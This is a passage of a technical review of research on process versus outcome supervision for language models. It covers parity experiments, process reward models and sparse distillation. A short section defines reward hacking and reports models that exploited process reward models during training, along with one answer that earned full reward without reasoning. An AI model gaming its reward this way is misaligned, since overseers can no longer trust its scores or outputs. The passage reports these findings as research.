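| Programs | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 71.1% | 72.4% | 86.9% | 87.3% |

Comparing only 50 programs with 100, or only 200 with 500, would suggest that the number of programs hardly matters. An experiment that finds no effect at one or two amounts of supervision may have missed the range where the amount matters most. Most of the remaining errors came from objects that the vision network couldn't recognize properly, which program labels can't fix.

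Almost all of these curves measure how often a model's answers are right, and a curve for how often its procedures are right can look quite different. With 9,000 training programs, Johnson and colleagues' model got most answers right, but about half the programs it produced were still wrong. They report that it needed about 20,000 training programs before nearly all the programs it produced were correct. For most networks, nobody can plot how often the procedure is right, because the network doesn't produce a program to read.

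## Parity: worked solutions in a minority of the data

Johnson and colleagues trained their picture-question model on a limited number of programs, then trained it further using only whether its answers were right. Developers of language models similarly train a model to predict the next token of a large body of text, which includes some worked solutions, and then use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied this method on parity, a task simple enough to calculate what each stage does.

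Each training sequence starts with *d* random bits. With probability *p*, the running parities come next, one per bit, and the last is the answer. Otherwise the answer comes straight after the bits. Both versions end with a stop token. For the string 1, 0, 1, the long version continues 1, 1, 0, stop, and the short version continues 0, stop. The input doesn't indicate which version will follow.

Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers on 256 fresh sequences per step for up to 50,000 steps, or about 12.8 million sequences. They tested the models mainly with *greedy decoding*, in which the model always outputs the token it assigns the highest probability. When 75% of the training sequences included the running parities, the models soon learned to write them out and always answered correctly. When only a small share did, the models gave one-token answers that were right half the time, and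 training on millions more sequences didn't help. For 25-bit strings, the models succeeded only when *p*, the share of training sequences that included the running parities, was above about 1/3.

### Where the one-third comes from

A long answer always begins with the first bit of the string, since that is the parity of the first bit alone. A short answer begins with the parity of the whole string, which equals the first bit half the time. A network that can't compute the whole parity in one step can't tell when the two will match. It therefore expects the first output token to equal the first bit with probability

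*p* + (1 − *p*)/2 = (1 + *p*)/2.

This is more than one half for any *p* above zero, so greedy decoding always starts with the first bit. The next token determines whether the answer will be long or short. Given that the output began with the first bit, the probabilities are

- continue: *p* / ((1 + *p*)/2) = 2*p*/(1 + *p*)
- stop: (1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*)

They are equal when 2*p* = 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = 1/3. The same calculation for 1,000 training sequences looks like this:

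| Share with running parities | Long answers | Short answers that begin with the first bit | Chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 450 | 18% |
| 25% | 250 | 375 | 40% |
| 33.3% | 333 | 333 | 50% |
| 40% | 400 | 300 | 57% |

Below the threshold, then, the network reports the first bit as its answer and stops.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove a matching result (Theorem 1) for a simpler model with one linear predictor for each output position. After a number of training steps polynomial in *d*, this model gives a long, correct answer with probability close to *p* and a short, correct one with probability close to (1 − *p*)/2. With greedy decoding, it outputs the first bit and stops if *p* is below 1/3, and writes every running parity if *p* is above 1/3. The theorem requires these probabilities to be more precise as *p* approaches 1/3, so training takes longer near the threshold.

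The theorem partly assumes the difficulty it describes, because its first predictor is linear and so could never learn to compute the parity of two or more bits directly. A transformer could learn to do this, for example by counting the ones as Shaw and colleagues' networks did. The evidence that transformers fail to learn the short answers is experimental. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives some theoretical support, with a bound on the error for parity that is favourable when training includes intermediate steps and much worse when it doesn't.

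### A procedure that greedy decoding hides

The networks below the threshold had learned more than greedy decoding showed. When Tsilivis and colleagues sampled tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities, the networks wrote long answers about as often as these appeared in the training data, and those answers were correct. The short answers were still guesses, right half the time, so overall accuracy was *p* + (1 − *p*)/2, or 62.5% for *p* = 25%.

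The network learned the step-by-step procedure from the worked solutions and used it a quarter of the time. Someone who tested only greedy answers would wrongly conclude that the solutions had taught it nothing.

### How rewarding correct answers doubles the odds

The simplest of the three reinforcement learning methods in the paper is STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. The model samples answers, a grader discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest. Long answers are almost always right, so nearly all of them survive, while half of the short ones are discarded. The share of long answers in the new training data is therefore

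*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/2) = 2*p*/(1 + *p*).

The odds of a long answer, *p*/(1 − *p*), have doubled. If the model learns to reproduce the new mixture, the odds double again in the next round. Starting from 1%, the share grows as follows:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of long answers | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.5% | 13.9% | 24.4% | 39.3% |

The sixth round passes one third, and greedy decoding switches from always giving short answers to always giving long, correct ones. In general, the share passes one third after the first whole number of rounds *n* for which

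*n* > log₂((1 − *p*)/*p*) − 1.

This agrees with Theorem 2 in the paper, which proves that the number of rounds needed is at most a constant times log((1 − *p*)/*p*). Even if only one sequence in a million had running parities, 19 rounds would be enough.

The theorem also requires that *p* not be exponentially small in *d*, because the model needs enough worked solutions to learn from. If *p* were 2^−50 for 50-bit strings, 49 rounds would suffice, but only about one sequence in 10^15 would have a worked solution, which is too few for the model to learn from. A share of 1/*d*², or one sequence in 2,500 for 50 bits, would satisfy the condition. The initial training must also be accurate, because an error in the model's share of long answers can double each round along with the share itself.

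Theorem 2 assumes a reward that checks every running parity the model writes, although it also accepts a correct answer with no steps. The theorem's reinforcement learning stage therefore still includes some process-level supervision. In the experiments, Tsilivis and colleagues also used a reward that checks only the final answer, and this was usually enough. The two rewards differ little when long answers are nearly always right, because a step-by-step check then removes few faulty solutions.

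Parity is also a slow case because its answer is easy to guess. If short answers are right with probability *g*, each round multiplies the odds of a long answer by 1/*g*. If *g* were one in a thousand, a single round would raise the share of long answers from 1% to 91%.

### Runs with 50 bits

Tsilivis and colleagues' main experiment used 50-bit strings and *p* = 25%. With next-token prediction alone, greedy accuracy was still about 50% after roughly ten million sequences. When they switched to reinforcement learning, accuracy rose to 100% after a tiny fraction of that many sequences, and answers grew from 1 token to 50.

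Most of these runs used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several answers to each input and makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. STaR and a third method, REINFORCE, also worked in most settings. The exception was STaR with a final-answer reward and very random sampling, which was unstable. STaR never trains on wrong answers as negative examples, and a final-answer reward also accepts long answers that are right by luck.

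Switching to reinforcement learning too early could fail. Some networks then learned to write longer answers but never became accurate. They had not yet learned to compute the running parities, so long answers were no more likely than short ones to earn the reward.

Runs with fewer worked solutions suggest how many the networks needed before the switch:

| Share with running parities | Steps before the switch | Worked solutions seen | Result of reinforcement learning |
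|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20,000 | 512,000 | Succeeded at most sampling settings |
| 5% | 20,000 | 256,000 | Unreliable |
| 5% | 50,000 | 640,000 | Succeeded more often |

The third column is the number of sequences multiplied by the share. It suggests that the number of worked solutions mattered more than the percentage, as it did in the calculation of how many traces are enough to rule out rival algorithms. But longer training also gave the networks more updates of every kind, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of worked solutions. Even the "rare" solutions numbered in the hundreds of thousands.

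### What changed and what didn't

The networks learned the procedure from the worked solutions, and reinforcement learning then made them use it more often. The 50-bit networks never learned to compute parity in a single step. They stopped answering directly because direct answers were right less often than worked ones.

With enough training on strings of only 11 or 12 bits, networks sometimes learned to give accurate one-token answers from next-token prediction alone, though for 12 bits only one run in three managed this within 100,000 steps. These networks may have memorised the answers, since there are only 4,096 12-bit strings and each would appear thousands of times in a run that long. Memorisation is impossible with 50 bits, which allow about 10^15 strings.

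Tsilivis and colleagues did not use probes or activation patching, so the evidence about the procedure comes from what the networks wrote, but it is still fairly good. A network could in principle produce each running parity by recounting all the bits so far, but to get the 50th it would then have to solve exactly the problem that the same network had failed to learn. It is much more likely that the network updates the previous parity. Tests on longer strings would help confirm this, but the experiments trained and tested on strings of the same length.

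A variation with errors in the worked solutions also fits this explanation. Each written parity had a 10% chance of being wrong given the one before it, and later parities built on the mistake. Over 50 bits, errors at that rate would make the last parity correct barely more than half the time. After next-token prediction, the networks' answers seemed unrelated to the true parity, but reinforcement learning still produced accurate networks under some combinations of method and sampling setting. This is probably because each step was correct given the one before it 90% of the time, so a network could learn the right update even though the final answers were almost uninformative.

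In another variation, the 15-bit training data included short answers, full solutions, and medium-length solutions that skipped every other running parity. Full and medium-length solutions each made up 10% of the data. The networks learned the full procedure first because each of its steps adds only one bit instead of two. When reinforcement learning started after 5,000 training steps, the networks ended up writing almost only full solutions, but when it started after 50,000, they used both full and medium-length ones.

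A length penalty made the networks that switched late use fewer steps without losing accuracy. The networks that switched early failed under the same penalty because they had not yet learned the shorter procedure. When the networks switched therefore affected which procedure the reward favoured, even though the training data and the reward were the same.

### Multiplication

Tsilivis and colleagues repeated the experiment with multiplication, using pairs of four-, five- or seven-digit numbers. They trained GPT-2 networks from random weights on 808,000 problems, a share *p* of which included the steps of long multiplication. When *p* was small, accuracy under greedy decoding stayed close to 0%. In some runs, the share of sampled answers that were correct rose to about *p*, which again suggests that the networks had learned the procedure but rarely used it.

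The threshold was close to one half instead of one third, probably because of the format of the answers. Every direct answer began with a special marker, whereas a worked solution began with a digit. Once a network can compute that digit, it gives the marker a probability of 1 − *p* and the digit a probability of *p*, so greedy decoding chooses the worked solution only if *p* exceeds one half. The one-third threshold therefore depends on how Tsilivis and colleagues formatted the parity data, and other formats can have different thresholds.

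Reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer quickly raised accuracy on most versions of the task. With five digits and *p* = 25%, for example, it worked from checkpoints where greedy accuracy was close to zero. It failed in the hardest setting, seven digits and *p* = 10%, because none of the three networks had learned from the worked solutions, even after up to 38 hours of training on a GPU. These results don't contradict Bai and colleagues, whose networks had to multiply without writing any steps.

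### Word problems and pretrained models

Tsilivis and colleagues also ran a less artificial test on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems with worked solutions. They took half of the training problems, removed the reasoning from about 95% of the solutions, and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained language model, on the result. Accuracy improved over 30 passes through the data but levelled off below that of a model trained with all the reasoning. GRPO on the other half of the problems then quickly closed the gap, even when it started after a single pass of fine-tuning.

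The model's written answers show the shift. At the start of reinforcement learning, the model made 32 attempts at a problem asking for a girl's age. Most contained no real reasoning, and the only one with the right answer, 13, had "could not solve the problem" in place of reasoning but still earned the full reward. After a little over 100 steps, nearly all the attempts at another problem were complete worked solutions with the right answer.

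The model had probably seen many worked solutions before fine-tuning, so the amount of process-level supervision it received is hard to estimate. Even when Tsilivis and colleagues removed all the reasoning from the fine-tuning data, two checkpoints reached good accuracy through reinforcement learning, without writing longer answers. With 5% of the reasoning left in, accuracy kept improving past that of the fully supervised model, and the solutions stopped resembling those in the fine-tuning data. The reward gave some credit for using the required format as well as for correct answers.

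Results were similar on MATH, a set of harder problems, with two Llama models that had already been trained to follow instructions. The models that had seen the fewest worked solutions gained the most from reinforcement learning, relative to where they started. But some switched to a solution style that was not in the fine-tuning data. Tsilivis and colleagues believe the developers had already trained these models heavily on MATH, in which case reinforcement learning may have brought back a procedure from that earlier training.

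### Rewarding each step or only the answer

All these networks had some worked solutions to learn from before they were trained with a reward. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that starts without that knowledge. Sparse Boolean functions give a yes-or-no answer that depends on only *k* of the *d* input bits. Examples are the parity of a secret set of bits, whether all the bits in the set are ones, and whether any of them is. In each case, the model has to find the right bits and combine them in pairs, level by level, as in Huang and colleagues' proof.

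Lyu and colleagues compare four ways to train a one-layer transformer that writes these intermediate values:

| Training signal | Earlier steps the model builds on | Result for parity |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for each step | Its own | Learns all steps in one update |
| Correct steps as targets | The correct ones | Learns all steps in one update |
| Correct steps as targets | Its own | Learns one step per update |
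| Reward for the final answer only | Its own | Almost no useful signal |

The methods in the first and third rows differ in how they treat a step that follows a mistake. Suppose a model writes 1 for a running parity that should be 0, and the next bit is 0. If it then writes 1 again, the new step follows correctly from the old one. The step reward in the first row counts it as correct, so the model can learn the second step before it has mastered the first. The fixed answer key in the third row counts it as wrong, so the later labels become useful only once the earlier steps are right. Lyu and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can also proceed step by step if the reward uses a fixed key. Whether the feedback judges each step by what the model has actually written therefore matters more than whether the training is supervised or uses rewards.

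For the last row, they consider how much the training signal depends on which set of bits is the right one. There are 2^*d* possible sets. If *M* limits the average squared size of the gradient of the model's final output, then the variance of the reward gradient across these sets is at most

*M* / 2^*d*.

For 50 bits, that is *M* divided by about 10^15. The gradient is almost the same whichever set is correct, so it carries almost no information about which bits to use. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) gives an intuitive reason. On random inputs, a chain of steps that uses a wrong bit still reaches the right answer half the time, so the reward often reinforces faulty chains.

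This is a limit on learning by gradients, since solving linear equations can recover the set from correct answers. If some answers are wrong at random, the problem appears hard for other methods too. According to *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, the best known algorithm then takes 2^O(*d*/log *d*) time, which is only slightly faster than exponential.

The positive results depend on a very simplified model. A mask lets each step read only the previous step's values, and Lyu and colleagues chose the network's activation function to suit the target function. "One update" means one large step along a gradient averaged over all possible inputs, not learning from one example. In a small experiment with 20 bits, 16 of them relevant, the first gradient pointed to the right bits at all four steps when each step had its own reward. With fixed targets and the model's own earlier steps, it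 was informative only about the first step.

The hardness result is compatible with Tsilivis and colleagues' success with final-answer rewards. Their networks already knew how to compute the running parities and only had to learn from the reward whether to write them out. Lyu and colleagues' model would have to discover the steps themselves from the reward. A few worked solutions can therefore make final-answer rewards useful, if the model learns enough from them to produce complete solutions some of the time.

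Revealing part of a solution may help when a model is otherwise too unlikely to earn a reward. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) uses a task made of a chain of small parities. Supervised training followed by ordinary reinforcement learning fails on this task because the chance of completing the whole chain correctly is exponentially small. Supplying part of the solution leaves a shorter, easier problem on which the model can earn a reward.

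Easier problems can have the same effect without any step-level information. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a one-layer transformer that is given two chains of linked points, with the links in arbitrary order, and must find the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. The model can write intermediate points, but the reward depends only on the endpoint it reaches. It could therefore earn a high reward by moving back and forth along the right chain until it happened to reach the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, if enough of the training problems start near the end of a chain, the model instead learns to follow the links forward one at a time. This procedure also works from starting points farther from the end than any in training. Without those easy problems, learning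 becomes infeasible as the chains grow, and even exponentially long training barely changes the model's behaviour.

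## Mathematical reasoning: feedback on individual steps

A program wrote the running parities that Tsilivis and colleagues' networks learned from. For math problems in ordinary language, people usually had to write or check the steps, which is slow and expensive. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first broad comparison of training with and without this human help. It used grade-school problems from GSM8K and a pretrained language model with 70 billion parameters.

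They measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of *correctly answered* problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step in the written solution.

One model learned from final answers. Prompted with five worked examples, it wrote 96 solutions to each training problem and then trained on those that reached the right answer, much as in STaR. Another model learned to imitate human-written solutions to about 7,100 problems. In testing, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

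| Trained on | Solution chosen by | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a solution will reach the right answer. The two kinds of training gave similar final-answer errors with either a majority vote or an outcome reward model, but the model trained on worked solutions made far fewer mistakes on the way to right answers. These trace error rates are imprecise because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% rate would be 7.9% if a step counted as wrong only when both annotators rejected it, and 31.7% if one rejection were enough.

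Only the last row uses human feedback on individual steps in the model's own solutions. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, which gave 9,856 step labels. Replacing the outcome reward model with one trained on these labels reduced the trace error from 4.4% to 3.5%, a difference of about two of the 200 solutions checked per model. Most of the improvement therefore came from the worked solutions and from using a reward model at all.

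The outcome reward model may have done so well because it had learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels used to train it only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a wrong step more easily than it can work out the answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

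A wrong written step doesn't necessarily mean the model used a wrong procedure. In one of their examples, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the problem asks how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, but explained the second step by writing "there are 2 days in a day". Training on worked solutions might reduce such errors by improving the model's wording.

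### A checker trained on 800,000 labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected far more step labels and used harder problems, from the MATH dataset. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and people marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

A process reward model can learn from these labels the same way a language model learns from text. Given the problem and the solution, it predicts a token that stands for the label after each step. Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 0.82. If one of those steps gets 10% instead, the score falls to 0.08.

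To answer a test problem, the generator writes many solutions and the process reward model picks the one it scores highest. With up to 1,860 solutions per problem, this method solved 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. It beat majority voting and an outcome reward model, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent physics, chemistry and mathematics exams, it solved 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

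The two reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They used the large process reward model in place of human annotators and trained small reward models on identical solutions with different labels. Step labels worked better at every size of dataset. (They also found that choosing which solutions to label made the labels go about 2.6 times as far.)

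The advantage of step labels is that they locate the mistake. For a correct solution, outcome and step labels give the same information. For a wrong solution with 11 steps, about the average in PRM800K, an outcome label shows only that the solution contains a mistake. If all positions are equally likely, identifying the first wrong step adds log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits. Lightman and colleagues labelled no steps after the first mistake, which keeps the comparison simple and the labelling effort similar.

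OpenAI's summary of this work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), presents the method as good for safety as well as accuracy, because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. Safer methods sometimes reduce performance, a loss known as an alignment tax. OpenAI describes the tax for process supervision as negative, at least in mathematics, meaning that the safer method also performed better.

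But the experiment used the step scores only to choose among the generator's solutions. It did not train the generator on them, so the generator's weights did not change. The 78.2% is therefore evidence about the checker and can't show that step feedback changed how a model solves problems. Testing that requires using the scores as a reward in training.

### Step labels without human annotators

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced human annotators with an automatic test of each step. A language model writes eight continuations from the step, and a program compares their final answers with the known one. In the version they mainly used, the step counts as good if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer. They labelled the steps of about 440,000 solutions this way.

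Such labels measure whether a model can still reach the answer, not whether the step is correct. If a model recovers from a wrong step in 10% of its continuations, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%, so the wrong step usually gets a good label. If a step is correct but the problem is so hard that only 5% of continuations succeed, all eight fail with probability 0.95⁸ = 66%, and the step gets a bad label.

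*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) found that step labels based on continuations match human judgements poorly, regardless of how many continuations there are or how capable the model is. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), notes that automatic labels can be less reliable than human ones, but that keeping only the labels on which different methods agree can help.

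Continuations also can't be checked without a final answer, which an open-ended proof doesn't have. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier for proofs written in ordinary language.

Another approach, in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), learns step scores from outcome labels alone. It trains a language model π as an outcome reward model, with the reward for a whole solution *y* defined as

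*r*(*y*) = β log(π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*)),

where π_ref is a fixed reference model and β sets the scale. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm splits into one term per token. Adding the terms for the tokens in a step gives the step a score. The training data only determine the total, however, and nothing forces the model to put the penalty on the step that contains the mistake.

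### Checkers that write out their reasoning

The process reward models described so far produce a score directly. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ThinkPRM, a set of models trained to write out a check of each step before judging it.

A reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, generated the training data by checking solutions from PRM800K. Its checks were kept only if they matched the human label on every step, followed the required format and weren't too long. Collection stopped at 1,000 checks, which cover about 8,000 human step labels. The comparison model, a conventional process reward model with the same 14-billion-parameter base, was trained on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K's training set.

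ThinkPRM did better with about 1% of the labels. It led by 8 percentage points on physics questions and by 4.5 on programming problems, although its training data were all mathematical. However, the count of 8,000 labels doesn't include all the supervision. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the text of the checks, and Khalifa and colleagues also needed human labels for the checks they rejected. When they filtered only by whether the verdict on the final answer was right, the resulting checker was substantially worse, even with almost twice as many examples.

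Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, used no step labels as supervision. In their method, TIPS, a model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then judges whether the whole solution is correct. The reward is 1 if this final judgement is right and 0 otherwise. The model's step labels don't affect the reward, but reasoning that finds the mistakes is more likely to lead to the right final judgement, so training tends to reinforce it.

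In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) removed the outcome labels too. They proposed a position for the first mistake in each solution, then inserted a plus sign after every step before it and a minus sign after the mistake. They measured the probability a language model assigned to these marks across many solutions jointly, and trained a process reward model to propose the positions that made the marks most probable.

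The table compares results on ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy at finding the first mistake in faulty solutions and accuracy at recognising correct solutions. Each figure is an average over four sets of problems. The 48.4 is the average of the four scores in Gadetsky and colleagues, and the other figures come from Fan and colleagues.

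| Checker | Human step labels | Other supervision for the checker | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | About 800,000 | None | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on Math-Shepherd labels | 0 | Continuations checked against final answers | 28.9 |
| ThinkPRM, 14 billion parameters | About 8,000 | Checks written by a 32-billion-parameter model | 59.1 |
| Implicit rewards, 4 billion parameters | 0 | 197,000 outcome labels | 41.5 |
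| Unsupervised, 14 billion parameters | 0 | The language model's own probabilities | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72 billion parameters | 0 | Continuations and a stronger model's judgements | 78.3 |
| TIPS, 4 billion parameters | 0 | 3,200 outcome labels | 85.2 |

TIPS scored highest of the trained checkers that Fan and colleagues compared. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9 with only a prompt. The scores in the table are weak evidence of how much a label helps, because the checkers start from different models. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the starting model for the best version of TIPS, already scored 60.3 before this training, more than the model trained on 800,000 human labels.

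### What a reward for the verdict can teach

Fan and colleagues give an information-theoretic reason to expect TIPS to work. Let *D* be whether the solution is correct, *Y* the true step labels, *Z* the reasoning the checker writes and *R* what it has already computed before writing. They prove that

I(*Z*; *Y* | *R*) ≥ H(*D* | *R*) − H_b(*P*_e) − H(*D* | *Y*, *R*).

The left side is how much information the written reasoning contains about which steps are valid. The terms on the right are the checker's initial uncertainty about the outcome, the entropy of its final error rate *P*_e, and the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were known. If these are 1 bit, 0.47 bits (for a 10% error rate) and 0.1 bits, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps.

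The inequality does not guarantee that the reasoning locates the mistake. If the step labels determine the outcome, reasoning that consists only of "there is a mistake somewhere" already contains information about the labels, and that can be enough to satisfy the inequality.

Something like this may have happened in one of their experiments, which trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the same kind of reward. The original version became better at judging whole solutions, but its score for locating mistakes peaked early and then fell. The other version, which had first learned from the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, improved at both.

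Getting better at locating mistakes also did little to help the model select correct solutions. TIPS raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. But when the model chose among eight solutions to each problem, it chose a correct one only slightly more often, 73.3% of the time instead of 72.8%. It would have reached 78.1% if it had always chosen a correct solution when there was one.

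The method also transferred less well to tasks in which a model uses tools over many turns, where the same model's accuracy at finding the first mistake rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues point out that a model can fail such tasks by omitting a necessary step, in which case none of the steps it did take is clearly wrong.

### Training on the scores

Using step scores as a reward changes the model that writes the solutions. Wang and colleagues rewarded Mistral-7B after every step, using their automatically trained process reward model, and compared this with a single reward at the end from an outcome reward model.

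| Training of Mistral-7B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Reward for the whole solution | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| Reward for each step | 84.1% | 33.0% |

Step rewards improved on the outcome reward by about two percentage points. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning produced nearly the same error rates with either kind of reward model, 12.9% with the process reward model and 12.7% with the outcome reward model. These results are compatible with Jia and colleagues' theorem that outcome rewards can carry nearly as much usable information as step rewards.

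Training tests a reward model more severely than selection does. Selection only requires ranking solutions that the generator would have written anyway, whereas training changes the generator in whatever way raises the score, including ways that exploit the reward model's mistakes (reward hacking).

Gadetsky and colleagues compared two process reward models with the same architecture, one trained on PRM800K's human labels and the other with their unsupervised method. When used to select among eight solutions, they gave the right answer 60.0% and 60.1% of the time. When used as a reward for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the human-labelled one was exploited so quickly that training collapsed within 50 iterations. Training with the unsupervised one ran to completion, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B ended with an average accuracy of 54.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 52.6% when the reward checked final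 answers. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, did learn to exploit the unsupervised reward. Gadetsky and colleagues have not established why the unsupervised reward model is more robust than the human-labelled one.

Some developers avoid the problem by not using a process reward model. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 learned long chains of reasoning from rewards for correct answers and the required format. *VeriGate* (2026) adds step scores while trying to keep the reliability of checked answers.

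Researchers did not examine the models' internals in any of these training experiments. Higher accuracy could come from learning a new method, making fewer mistakes with an old one, or using a good one more often, as in Tsilivis and colleagues' parity networks.

### Feedback on one token per solution

The most extreme reduction in the dose comes from a study of distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model. In *on-policy* distillation, the student writes its own solution and the teacher scores every token of it. The reward for token *y*_t is

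*r*_t = log π_teacher(*y*_t) − log π_student(*y*_t),

where both probabilities depend on the problem and the text so far. If the student gave its token a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 60%, the reward is log 3 = 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the student gave it 50% and the teacher gives it 0.01%, the reward is −8.5, and training makes it less likely.

In *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept only a few of these rewards. They chose tokens at random, or those with the highest reward, the lowest reward or both. They tested nine student-teacher pairs from the Qwen3 family, training on about 17,000 competition problems. The table shows three of the pairs, with their average accuracy on three school mathematics competitions, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT February 2025. The teacher in the middle column is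 the student's own base model after further reinforcement learning.

| Tokens that count in each solution | 1.7B student, 30B teacher | 4B student, 4B teacher | 8B student, 4B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 8.7% | 6.1% | 19.3% |
| All | 27.5% | 16.1% | 47.5% |
| One at random | 15.6% | 10.8% | 29.9% |
| 0.1% at random | 25.6% | 11.4% | 44.4% |
| Lowest reward | 26.8% | 14.3% | 42.8% |
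| Highest reward | 29.0% | 16.4% | 48.1% |
| Highest and lowest | 28.9% | 15.4% | 49.3% |
| Top 0.05% and bottom 0.05% | 30.1% | 14.3% | 46.1% |
| Teacher's own accuracy | 59.0% | 15.8% | 46.8% |

In these three pairs, training on one or two well-chosen tokens per solution did at least as well as training on every token. Training on a random 0.1% of tokens gave about 90% of the full improvement in the first and third pairs, but only about half in the second.

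Liu, Xu and colleagues report that at least one sparse method beat full supervision in seven of the nine pairs and matched it in the other two. But they tried six sparse methods and picked the best for each pair afterwards. If the six sparse methods and full supervision differed only by chance, the best of the six would beat full supervision six times out of seven, or in about eight of the nine pairs. The result is therefore good evidence that very sparse supervision can match full supervision, but weak evidence that it is better.

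The percentages also overstate the savings. The students still wrote as many solutions as before, which takes most of the computing time. The teacher has to score the whole solution to find the tokens with the highest and lowest rewards, so methods that train on only those tokens still need feedback on every token. Only random selection would reduce the number of tokens the teacher has to judge, but a single random token per solution gave less than half of the full improvement in all three pairs.

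A human checker would often have chosen different tokens. Liu, Xu and colleagues inspected the tokens chosen in the first 20 training steps of one pair. Tokens with very high rewards included digits, the beginnings of formulas, and words such as "Wait" and "But" that change the direction of the reasoning. Most tokens with very low rewards were correct but not what the teacher would have written, and only a few were mathematical errors. The result therefore doesn't imply that a person could get the same benefit by checking 0.1% of a model's steps for correctness.

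In the pair with two 4B models, training on only the highest-reward token gave nearly the same accuracy as training on all tokens (16.4% and 16.1%), but it left the student much less like its teacher. The reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student's token probabilities differ from the teacher's, was 0.441 before training. It fell to 0.005 after training on all tokens, but only to 0.428 after training on the highest-reward token. This difference could reflect different methods of solving the problems or only differences in wording, and the study doesn't distinguish between them.

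Similar results held for programming problems. With a pair of Llama models, however, only two of the sparse methods matched full supervision, and the others failed to improve the student. With Gemma and Mistral models, even full supervision didn't help. Sparse versions of the reinforcement learning method PPO improved a Qwen3 model, but in preliminary tests GRPO and REINFORCE, which give every token in a solution the same reward, did not.

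### Drawing out an old ability or teaching a new one

Many researchers suspect that such small amounts of supervision work because the model already has the ability from pretraining and only needs to be trained to use it. In ThinkPRM, for example, the untrained models often repeated themselves, tried to solve the problem themselves or gave a verdict in the wrong format. After training on 1,000 checks, the smallest model's score on difficult problems rose by more than 70 points, and the share of unusable verdicts fell sharply for most models. Such a large improvement from so few examples is easier to explain if the model mainly learned to finish its checks and report them properly.

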